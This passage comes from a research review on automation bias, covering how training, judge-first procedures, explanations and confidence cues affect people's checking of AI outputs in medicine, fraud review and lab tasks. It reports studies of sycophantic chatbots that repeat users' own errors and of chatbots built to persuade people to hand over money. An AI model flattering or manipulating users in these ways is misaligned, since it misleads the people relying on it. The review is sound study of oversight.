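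This complicates any procedure in which reviewers judge a case before seeing the output. An officer who has used a fraud tool for a year may bring some of its biases to a first judgment. If the officer and the tool then agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges. These experiments don't show how quickly the influence fades, because participants judged the unassisted samples straight after the assisted ones, and Vicente and Matute's online participants finished everything in about 14 minutes.

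### General lessons about AI

Courses in AI literacy ask much more of people than a warning, which takes seconds to read.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and choose the higher-scoring of two answers. They also learn why such models invent facts and how the models can use emotional appeals. Of 274 US adults, 141 took the tutorial and 133 watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to a children's charity, hand over money for no particular cause, or book a featured hotel.

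People who took the tutorial rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did (55.2 versus 51.4 on a scale from 10 to 70). Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so the fall is not evidence for the tutorial in particular. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust may have fallen because both lessons covered the limitations of AI.

Fan and colleagues also measured what people did, and found that the odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial than after the video. Odds are not the same as probability. If half the video group had been persuaded, this would mean about 37% of the tutorial group had been. The estimate is uncertain, and the reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

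Resisting a chatbot differs from catching a wrong output. Refusing to pay a chatbot with no stated cause is probably a good decision, but refusing to help a children's charity does not correct an error. The tutorial group gave in less often in all three situations, which could mean that they became harder to persuade of anything. Fan and colleagues point out that those who did pay gave more to the charity than those in the video group (an average of $72 against $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 against $61). This is some evidence of better judgment, but it compares only people whom the chatbot persuaded, and the tutorial may have changed which people those were.

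A different sort of lesson teaches people to get better answers from chatbots. Chatbots can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied this with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their importance for survival in an imagined emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then gave a final answer. They did this twice before a lesson and twice after.

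All participants watched a video about AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned to write clear, well-structured prompts. The other learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. Afterwards, GPT-4o was much less likely to put the second group's mistaken items in the exact positions they had given them. But it still included their mistaken items about as often as before, and their final rankings were no more accurate.

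The second group's rankings matched GPT-4o's more closely at the start, so part of the later drop may be a return to normal. Both groups watched the literacy video, so the experiment also cannot compare literacy teaching with none. But neither group's final accuracy improved significantly from the first pair of tasks to the second, which is a poor result for the video and prompting advice together.

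Koyuturk and colleagues also found that people who began with worse rankings got worse advice, and that the more of their errors GPT-4o repeated, the worse their final answers were. This suggests another way to misread an output. People who type in a tentative answer may take the reply as a second opinion when it partly repeats their own. A newer model might do this less, but users would still have trouble telling confirmation from repetition unless they asked again without giving their answer.

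### Practising on failures

A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. A 2008 experiment suggests that training can at least reduce it, but only for failures of the kind people have practised on.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find faults themselves, then trained with the aid on another day. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two out of ten faults during training.

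In the test that followed, 14 faults occurred over 100 minutes. The aid gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. At the first missing alarm, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised. At the second, the figures were 22% and 18%, apparently because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first failure.

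Practice made no difference when the aid gave the wrong diagnosis. About three quarters of the students ordered the wrong repair, roughly equal numbers from each group. Bahner and colleagues found the reason in the students' mouse clicks. Students who had met missing alarms in training looked at the system's readings more often while everything seemed normal, but when the aid named a fault, both groups looked at only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify it.

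Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which people who had practised on false diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Because distrust of one function did not spread to the other, they recommend that training include failures of every main function.

The study was very small (one student's data were excluded because he ignored the procedure) and tested only one false diagnosis, so the exact percentages mean little. It also did not measure how often students rejected a correct diagnosis. Still, it directly compares two ways of teaching, and the difference at the first missing alarm is large. It also shows that checking is not always enough, since a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair did so after looking at every reading they needed to reject the diagnosis.

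Such narrow learning could even help the benefits officer. Practising on false flags would teach her to check flags more carefully without leading her to review unflagged claims, where her review does more harm than good. A nurse using the Epic Sepsis Model would instead need to practise on cases the model missed.

Training can also have people practise good habits instead of showing them failures. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge the movements of ships with a machine learning aid. At first, participants had to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Once they could choose, they did both less than the training had required, but still performed better than in trials without the aid. Some of that improvement may have come from the aid rather than the practice. The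 drop in evidence-gathering is a reason to doubt that a habit learned on a course will last in an office where nobody requires it.

### Learning where a system fails

Another approach is to tell people which cases an AI handles well or badly. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes an algorithm that finds groups of cases where people should rely more on the AI or more on themselves. The researchers described these groups in words and taught the descriptions to users in an introductory session.

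In one experiment, participants looked for traffic lights in images. People and the AI were each right about 79% of the time alone, but people who used the AI without the teaching session were right only 77% of the time. The session raised their accuracy. A simpler introduction, without the groups the algorithm had found, did not raise it significantly, so familiarity with the task is unlikely to explain the gain. Participants who had the full session also relied on the AI 9% more. Teaching seems to have helped partly by making people accept more of the AI's advice, which a warning would have been unlikely to do.

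The session had no additional effect in a second experiment, which used multiple-choice questions. The AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people on their own. With its help, people reached about 75% accuracy, slightly better than the AI alone, whether or not they had the session. When an AI is that much more accurate than its users, there are fewer cases where they should overrule it, so they have less to gain from knowing where it is weak.

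This sort of teaching could help the benefits officer tell right flags from wrong ones, which a general warning or an error rate does not do. Suppose she learns that the tool misreads irregular wages, and that 200 of its 585 flags are on seasonal workers, only four of whom are committing fraud. If she dismissed all 200 without opening a file, she would reject 196 of the 495 wrong flags (40%) and only four of the 90 right ones (4%). Of the remaining 385 flags, 22% would be right, compared with 15% of the original 585.

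The officer could not learn this from a general course, because it is specific to one tool and one set of claimants. The agency would have to follow up its flags, look for patterns in the mistakes, and repeat the work whenever the tool changed. A rule this simple would also miss the four real frauds, and others might learn to imitate them.

People can also learn a rule without understanding it. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) describes tutorials that taught online participants which features a model used to separate deceptive from genuine text. Participants commented that the tutorials were useful, but that they could not see why particular words suggested that a text was deceptive or genuine. Someone who doesn't know why a word matters will struggle to tell when the model is wrong about it.

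### Feeling competent

Courses could also make people more confident without making them better reviewers. An officer who came to trust her own judgment too much would reject more correct flags, much as the fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' study overruled good advice. An officer who felt she understood the tool might instead accept its outputs with less checking.

Self-ratings cannot show which of these happens, if either does. After the LLMimic tutorial, participants rated themselves higher on several skills, including choosing a tool to program an AI. An exercise in predicting words teaches little about choosing such a tool, so part of the rise may be confidence rather than knowledge. Fan and colleagues' persuasion test is better evidence for the tutorial than the literacy score, but it also does not show whether participants became more discerning or just more resistant.

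People's opinions of an AI can also be misleading. In all three of Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants who accepted more of the AI's wrong answers tended to rate it as more helpful. If an organisation judged a tool or a course by asking staff how useful they found it, some of the highest ratings would come from the staff who accepted the most wrong answers.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy rose overall, mostly among students who had done badly at first. It improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy had not changed, so they apparently noticed its influence without being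 able to tell whether it had helped them.

Every student heard the lecture, so the exercise cannot show whether more or fewer than 26 would have done worse without it. It does show that some students who have heard a lecture on AI's limitations can still be misled by bad advice minutes after partly working out a case for themselves. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such lectures with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion afterwards. There, a student could find out which way the chatbot had moved her ranking and look for the point in the case where she should have stopped following it.

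## Experiments on review procedures

The medical students in Hayden and colleagues' exercise had to rank the possible diagnoses before they consulted the chatbot. An organisation can require this without training anyone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves, such as making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, and those that help people understand the AI system, such as explanations.

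### Judging first

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed photographs of meals to 199 online participants. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals.

The experiment tested three ways of making people think before they followed the AI. Some participants made both choices alone, then saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation and could change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion and saw a message that the AI was processing the image. Others saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. For comparison, participants also worked with no AI, or with a suggestion and explanation that appeared immediately.

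When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once named the right ingredient only 8% of the time. With the three procedures, the figure was 27%, still well below the 49% for people with no AI. Acceptance of the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 64% to 48%. Other wrong answers stayed at just over a quarter of answers, so people who stopped following the AI seem mostly to have found the right ingredient.

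But accuracy across all meals was almost the same with the procedures (57%) as without them (56%). Because the AI was right about three quarters of the meals, these averages imply that people also rejected more of its right suggestions, about 33% instead of 28%. This small loss nearly cancelled the large gain on the meals the AI got wrong. By the same rough arithmetic, *d′*, the measure of discrimination, was about 0.2 without the procedures and 0.5 with them. People became more suspicious and also slightly better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. The three procedures did not differ significantly, so making people judge first may work no better than making them wait half a minute.

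Participants found the procedures more complex than getting the suggestion at once. Those who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, also preferred getting the suggestion at once, although they benefited most from the procedures. When the AI was wrong, they got both the ingredient and the replacement right for 11% of meals, up from 2%. The other participants' share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change, although they too became better at naming the ingredient. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions (sample of 373) in which three such procedures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

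Professionals may react differently, because they have their own ways of working. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested judging first on 19 veterinary radiologists, each of whom examined 40 X-rays of dogs. The steps were as follows:

1. The radiologist examines the X-ray while the software hides the AI's results.
2. For each of 33 possible findings, she estimates how likely it is, marks it present or absent, and notes whether she would ask a colleague for a second opinion.
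3. She clicks a button to reveal the AI's confidence in each finding, with a red triangle beside any finding at 60% or more.
4. She changes any answers she wishes and submits the case, which she cannot reopen.

The comparison group, which saw the X-ray and the AI's results together, marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, against 65% for those who judged the X-ray first. The difference came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. For critical findings, where a mistake would matter most, the figures were 67% and 65%.

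Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, where the answer key was most reliable. On these findings, radiologists who judged first rejected 66% of the AI's wrong outputs and 6% of its right ones, compared with 62% and 4% in the other group. These rates give a *d′* of about 2.0 for both groups. Judging first therefore seems to have made the radiologists more independent of the AI without making them better at telling its right outputs from its wrong ones, although differences this small are very uncertain with 19 people. Across all findings, accuracy was 90% for those who judged first, 91% for the others and 94% for the AI alone.

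Judging each image before seeing the AI's output added no measurable time. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per image, though individuals varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's output from the start wanted a second opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who had judged first. Some radiologists in both groups never asked for one, so a few individuals may account for much of this gap. Still, if a hospital relies on radiologists to consult a colleague when they disagree with the AI, having them judge first might weaken that safeguard.

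Having reviewers judge a case before they see the tool's output is also harder to arrange for a fraud flag than for an X-ray. An officer who receives only flagged claims knows the output before she opens the file. To hide it, the agency would have to mix in unflagged claims. Adding 585 of them would double her work and add, on average, less than one fraudulent claim. The agency could instead hide only the score and the reasons for the flag until she has recorded a judgment. This would take less work, but she would still know that the tool had flagged the claim.

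### What happens to the first judgment

People tend to stay close to the first figure or answer they have in mind, which psychologists call anchoring. Having reviewers judge first is meant to stop the AI's output from becoming the anchor, but their own answer can become one instead. The radiologists who judged first changed their minds in only 5% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate.

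People seem less likely to adopt an AI's answer when they are confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 answers from 27 people whose first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. This held after accounting for whether the person and the AI were right, so it was not simply that confident people had better reason to keep their answers. The sample was small, and the researchers chose this analysis after the experiment.

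*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments, including one by Cabitza and colleagues on medical diagnosis. In that experiment, people who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's stuck to it if the AI disagreed, but came to trust the AI too much later on if it agreed. Reviewers may therefore trust an AI too much on hard cases because it agreed with them on easy ones.

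People can also abandon their first judgment too easily. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave 150 online participants three criminal cases. Each case included seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence, and participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Half of them recorded this rating first and then saw the assessment of a supposed AI, which they could confirm or change. The other half did these two steps in the reverse order. In the third case, the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses.

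In that case, 66% of the people who judged first gave the right rating, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment. But once the people who had judged first saw the assessment, only 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% of the other group who were right with the assessment in view. Few people accepted the AI's verdict outright. Of the 74 who had judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, 32 were right, and the other 32 settled on "medium", which neither the witnesses nor the AI supported.

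A second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and clearer evidence, had much the same result. After seeing the wrong assessments, 31% of those who had judged first and 30% of the others got all three misjudged cases right. Judging first had produced better judgments, but the improvement disappeared once people saw the assessments.

In the first experiment, judging first also had a disadvantage when the AI was right. Only 35% of those who judged first rated both of the other cases correctly on their own, compared with 63% of those who had seen the AI's correct assessments. The larger experiment found no significant difference of this kind.

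The time reviewers have can affect whether they rely too much or too little on the AI. According to Romeo and Conti, Cao and colleagues found that people trusted their own judgment more when they had longer to look at a case before seeing the AI's advice, and gave more weight to the AI when they had less time afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts' final estimates reflected their own first estimates and the AI's about equally, and time pressure strengthened the AI's influence. Equal weighting is sensible when both estimates are about equally good and their errors are independent, but the experts would need to know how accurate the AI was to tell whether these conditions held.

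Agudo and colleagues suggest that people decide first, use the AI as a second opinion, and have another person or a committee settle any disagreement. An organisation could do this by locking the first judgment and passing both answers on, instead of asking the original reviewer to reconcile them. No participant in the experiments followed this procedure. Its value would depend on whether whoever settled the disagreement had better evidence, or at least judged the case without knowing which answer came from the AI.

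### Prompted doubt

A procedure can also require reviewers to question an output they have already seen. In the simplest version, a question appears on the screen and the reviewer must answer it before continuing. The benefits officer might have to write down a possible innocent explanation for the flagged wages and which document would confirm it.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) tested prompts of this sort by comparing the decisions people made with ordinary AI advice to those they made later with an added form of support. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence barely changed how well their reliance matched the AI's accuracy. Questions about the AI's suggestion made people think more critically about it, but they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Showing how confident the AI was worked better, since people followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

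Confidence figures can help reviewers tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones because they give information about the particular case, whereas a request to reflect is the same every time. But they do not always work. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who also saw a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain did no better than people who saw only the suggestion and its explanation.

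Presenting the case for more than one answer can also prompt doubt. In "evaluative AI", which Tim Miller proposed in 2023, the system gives evidence for and against each possible answer and lets the person choose. A team can do something similar by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each output. The advocate helps reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones only by finding stronger objections to the wrong ones, which requires access to evidence as well as skill at arguing.

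"Why might this flag be wrong?" is therefore a weaker prompt for the benefits officer than "Does the employer's wage record match the claim?" She can invent an answer to the first question for any of the 585 flags, but to answer the second she has to check the wage record, and the result should differ between honest and fraudulent claims.

### Responsibility, pay and feedback

Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which people selected job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly when they were told that it could make mistakes, and those who checked more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Emphasising participants' responsibility for the decision did not significantly change how thoroughly they checked.

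The link between checking and accuracy suggests that people who checked more were better at telling correct AI outputs from incorrect ones, since rejecting outputs indiscriminately would not normally make decisions more accurate. But people who choose to check thoroughly may also be better at the task, so the result does not show how much accuracy would improve if a manager made everyone check.

Money can motivate people to check an AI's output when a reminder of responsibility does not. In a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong routes when they earned more for a correct solution. Paying the officer more would achieve much less if the file, unlike a maze, contained nothing that could show whether the output was right.

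The officer's decisions also depend on what the agency rewards and penalises. If it penalises her only for frauds she lets through, her safest course is to stop every flagged payment, including the 495 to honest claimants. If it penalises her only when an honest claimant complains, her safest course is to release them all. Even a bonus for the share of flags she judges correctly would encourage her to release them all, since she would be right 85% of the time without opening a file. The bonus would have to reflect how bad each kind of mistake is, and the agency could pay it fairly only if someone established which flagged claims were fraudulent.

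Feedback has also had mixed results. Romeo and Conti report that feedback designed to adjust people's trust in the AI did not reduce overreliance in a 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft. In Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft simulation, most people who had overlooked one missing alarm noticed the next. Learning that they have just missed a fault may help people more than being told how far to trust a system, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

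### When explanations help

Developers often provide explanations of an AI's outputs so that users can judge them. Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Complex explanations can overload people, while very simple ones can encourage misplaced trust. In one of the experiments, radiologists saw heatmaps marking the areas of a mammogram on which the AI had based its reading. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to promote overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest.

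Romeo and Conti therefore favour designs that get users to verify outputs independently. The 35 experiments used different tasks and measures, so the review is better evidence that explanations are unreliable than of how large their effect is.

The same problem appears with text from a language model. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The researchers chose the cases so that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, labelled 80% of them correctly. Participants saw the label alone, with a written reason, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both.

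Adding written reasons to the labels made people reject fewer wrong labels (about 23%, down from 29% with the label alone) and fewer right ones (about 14%, down from 17%), based on the averages for the two conditions. *d′* stayed close to 0.4, so the reasons made people more trusting but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. They also raised the time per case from about 6 seconds to 11 without significantly improving accuracy. Highlighting also took people longer, but had no significant effect on the acceptance of wrong labels.

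The tutors were no more accurate than the lay people when working alone, yet they overruled more of GPT-4's correct labels. With AI help, both groups did better than people without it but worse than GPT-4 alone. Buçinca and colleagues list earlier experiments with the same outcome, on tasks from predicting loan defaults to choosing medical treatments. A review procedure may help people catch more errors and still leave them performing worse than the AI alone, as Buçinca and colleagues' procedure did.

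Explaining an AI's recommendation can help a person avoid mistakes in some ways and lead them into mistakes in others. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 online participants classified prices with an AI's help, and some were shown how individual features had affected its recommendation. These explanations made the system seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer changes from a right answer to a wrong one. But greater transparency was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a tendency to hold the AI responsible for the decision, both of which were associated with more such changes. The experiment varied only the explanations and measured trust and responsibility by questionnaire, so it is weaker evidence that these attitudes caused the mistakes than it is for the effects of the explanations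 themselves.

If this account is right, an organisation could undermine its own procedure by telling reviewers that they are responsible while giving them explanations that make the AI seem responsible.

Explanations work best when they make an error easy to see, as when the route drawn on Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze went through a wall. *AI Watchdog* cites a related finding that showing people part of an AI's solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing them the complete solution reduced it more. This may be because a partial solution can leave out the step that contains the error.

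For generated text, a link to a source may be more useful than an explanation. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, describe research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's trust in both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources made people more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. This benefit depends on the source being real and on people opening it. Before accepting a text, a reviewer can choose the claims that matter most to the decision, open the source for each, and find the passage that supports it.

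Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI expressed uncertainty ("I'm not sure, but..."), though the effect depended on the wording. Such a phrase can help people tell wrong answers from right ones only if it appears more often in the wrong ones. If a developer added it to every answer, it would become another general warning.

### Reliance that builds up over time

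The way an AI presents its help may affect how well people check it later. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola summarises his own research comparing systems that give direct answers with systems that support deliberation. People who got direct answers tended to rely on the system more over time, which made them less able to notice even obvious errors when it later gave incorrect guidance. His summary gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was or how quickly it developed.

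This could make a short experiment a poor guide to what happens over years of work. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study finished in about 15 minutes, and the suggestion was wrong for one meal in four, on average. An officer reviewing all 10,000 claims would see the fraud tool make a mistake on about one claim in 20. She might go weeks without finding a mistake, particularly among the unflagged claims, and her careful first judgment could become a formality she completes before opening the tool.

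Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect a system's failures after repeated exposure to it. An agency could do this by seeding an officer's cases with the same number of errors in her first month and again after a year. It would also need to compare how many correct outputs she rejected each time, in case she had become more or less suspicious of outputs in general.

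## Trials with doctors, officers and officials

Most experiments described so far used students or online volunteers. The expertise of doctors, officers and officials could help them notice a wrong output, but it could also make them more likely to overrule a correct one. Researchers usually test professionals on written cases with known answers so they can plant errors without harming anyone.

### Three trials in Pakistan

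Researchers based in Lahore have run three randomised trials in which doctors diagnosed written cases and some or all of them could use a large language model. Every doctor had first taken a course on these models.

An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the two groups scored 76% and 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

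The first Lahore trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 60 doctors trained in using LLMs. Those who could consult a model scored 71.4% per case, compared with 42.6% for those who could not, and both groups took about ten minutes a case. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who used it.

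The researchers concluded that doctors need education in AI. However, both groups had taken the course, so the trial measured the benefit of having a model, not of taking the course. The doctors without a model also scored far lower than those in Goh and colleagues' trial, which may have left them more to gain. Differences in the cases, models and doctors may all help explain why one trial found a large benefit and the other almost none.

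The second trial tested what happens when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026, describes 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could choose to open a recommendation from GPT-4o for each. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants opened the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

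The doctors who got the altered recommendations scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. They also put the right diagnosis first less often (76.1% against 90.5%). Since only three of their six cases contained errors, the gap in scores on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. Part of the overall gap may have come from the other three cases, if doctors who spotted an error began to distrust correct recommendations too.

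Doctors in both groups had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled by bad advice, but not whether training has an effect. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 30. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning doctors to take the course before or after the test and giving both groups the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations.

The high error rate also limits how far the trial's results apply to ordinary practice. If one recommendation in 20 were wrong, a loss of 28 points on each such case would lower a doctor's average by only 1.4 points. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the age of GPT-4o matters less than it would in a test of the model's accuracy. But a newer model might make rarer mistakes that are harder to notice than the ones they planted.

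### Bad advice from any source

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu have raised the more basic objection that bad information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor might have made the same mistakes after reading the same words in a colleague's note. The *NEJM AI* trial can't rule this out, because all of its recommendations came from ChatGPT.

The trial also had no group working without recommendations, so the gap may partly reflect how much correct recommendations helped the other doctors. Suppose doctors would score 65% on the three altered cases working alone, 87% with correct recommendations and 59% with wrong ones. Wrong recommendations would then account for only six points of the 28-point gap, and the help from correct ones would account for the other 22.

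Researchers could test whether wrong recommendations do more harm when doctors believe they come from AI. They could give doctors identical recommendations, some right and some wrong, and randomly attribute them to an AI system, a senior colleague or a textbook. A control group would get no recommendations. If the wrong recommendations did equal harm under every label, automation as such would not be the problem, and a lesson in checking any claim might help as much as a course on AI. If they did more harm under the AI label, the case for teaching people about AI in particular would be stronger.

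### A traffic light for doubtful advice

In the third Lahore trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a change to the screen instead of more teaching. Each of the 72 trained doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. This time, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors for every doctor.

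Half of the doctors also saw a "nudge" with two parts. One was a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical datasets. The other was an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, with a coloured light, which came from averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. The trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2026), sets out the colours:

- Red meant that the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the datasets.
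- Orange meant that it was at or above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models fully agreed, although the screen still advised caution.

Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be slight or substantial. Markers who did not know which group a doctor was in gave up to 18 points for the final diagnosis and one point for each correct piece of supporting or opposing evidence. A doctor who followed a recommendation to the wrong diagnosis would therefore have lost much of the score.

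The 7.6 points are an average over cases with right and wrong advice, and the nudge's overall effect depends on how often the advice is wrong. The nudge might have raised scores by 15.2 points where the advice was wrong and left them unchanged where it was right, or raised them by 20 points where the advice was wrong and lowered them by 4.8 where it was right. In a clinic where one recommendation in ten was wrong, the first effect would raise the average score by about 1.5 points, while the second would lower it by about 2.3.

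The light is the more promising part of the nudge, since it varies from case to case, like the confidence figures discussed earlier, and gives the doctor three further assessments. But the trial may have made those assessments look more useful than they would be in practice. Other models can probably detect an error inserted by a researcher more easily than one ChatGPT made itself, because models trained on similar material may make the same mistake and so give a wrong recommendation a green light. A trial using ChatGPT's natural errors would show how often this happens.

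### Experience and wrong suggestions

Experience in the task may protect people from AI errors more than knowledge of AI does. Sánchez reviews a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Of the 40 suggestions in the main test, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

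Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. No group read the same images without the AI's suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of those mistakes the AI caused. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments like this one as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of an effect.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested 21 clinicians, none of whom had any formal education in AI. Each read four real children's records and judged whether the child had autism. For two of the records, software underlined relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had not finished their medical training were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 66.7% of the time. When the suggestion was right, the trainees were right more often than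 the fully trained clinicians (69% against 56%).

The fully trained clinicians relied less on the software, both when it was right and when it was wrong. But judging by the percentages, only ten decisions in the study involved a wrong suggestion, and trainees made four of them. One different answer would have changed the trainees' figure from 0% to 25%. Clinicians were about as confident when the software was wrong as when it was right, so a hospital could not have used their confidence to identify the cases that needed a second look.

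### Explaining a prediction or hiding it

Developers have tried to help doctors by explaining an AI's predictions or by withholding doubtful ones. *AI Consilium (2026)*, a paper on AI second opinions, describes a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations did not remove the harm. Experiments with lay participants found similar results for explanations.

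In a later experiment, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tried hiding the predictions most likely to mislead (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025). They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. Pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them may cause it, so a patient may need several treatments or none.

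Each clinician saw nine patients from a set of 45 based on real records. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, an AI model gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of the three conditions, and in three of these six cases at least one score was potentially misleading. Half of the clinicians saw every score. For the other half, the software replaced the potentially misleading scores with a message that the model "defers to you".

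For conditions where the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when they could see its scores. Hiding those scores restored some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they had without AI, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before.

They may have misread the missing score as a sign that the condition was unlikely. After the three unaided cases and before the first one with AI, they had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". This general instruction about what the message meant apparently did not stop the message from influencing them. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

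Unlike the *NEJM AI* trial, the experiment has an unaided baseline, but clinicians always did the unaided cases first, so practice or fatigue may account for some of the difference. Its method of hiding predictions was also better than a hospital could expect, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and hid every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. A working system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would leave some of them on the screen.

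### When a citation seems to support the answer

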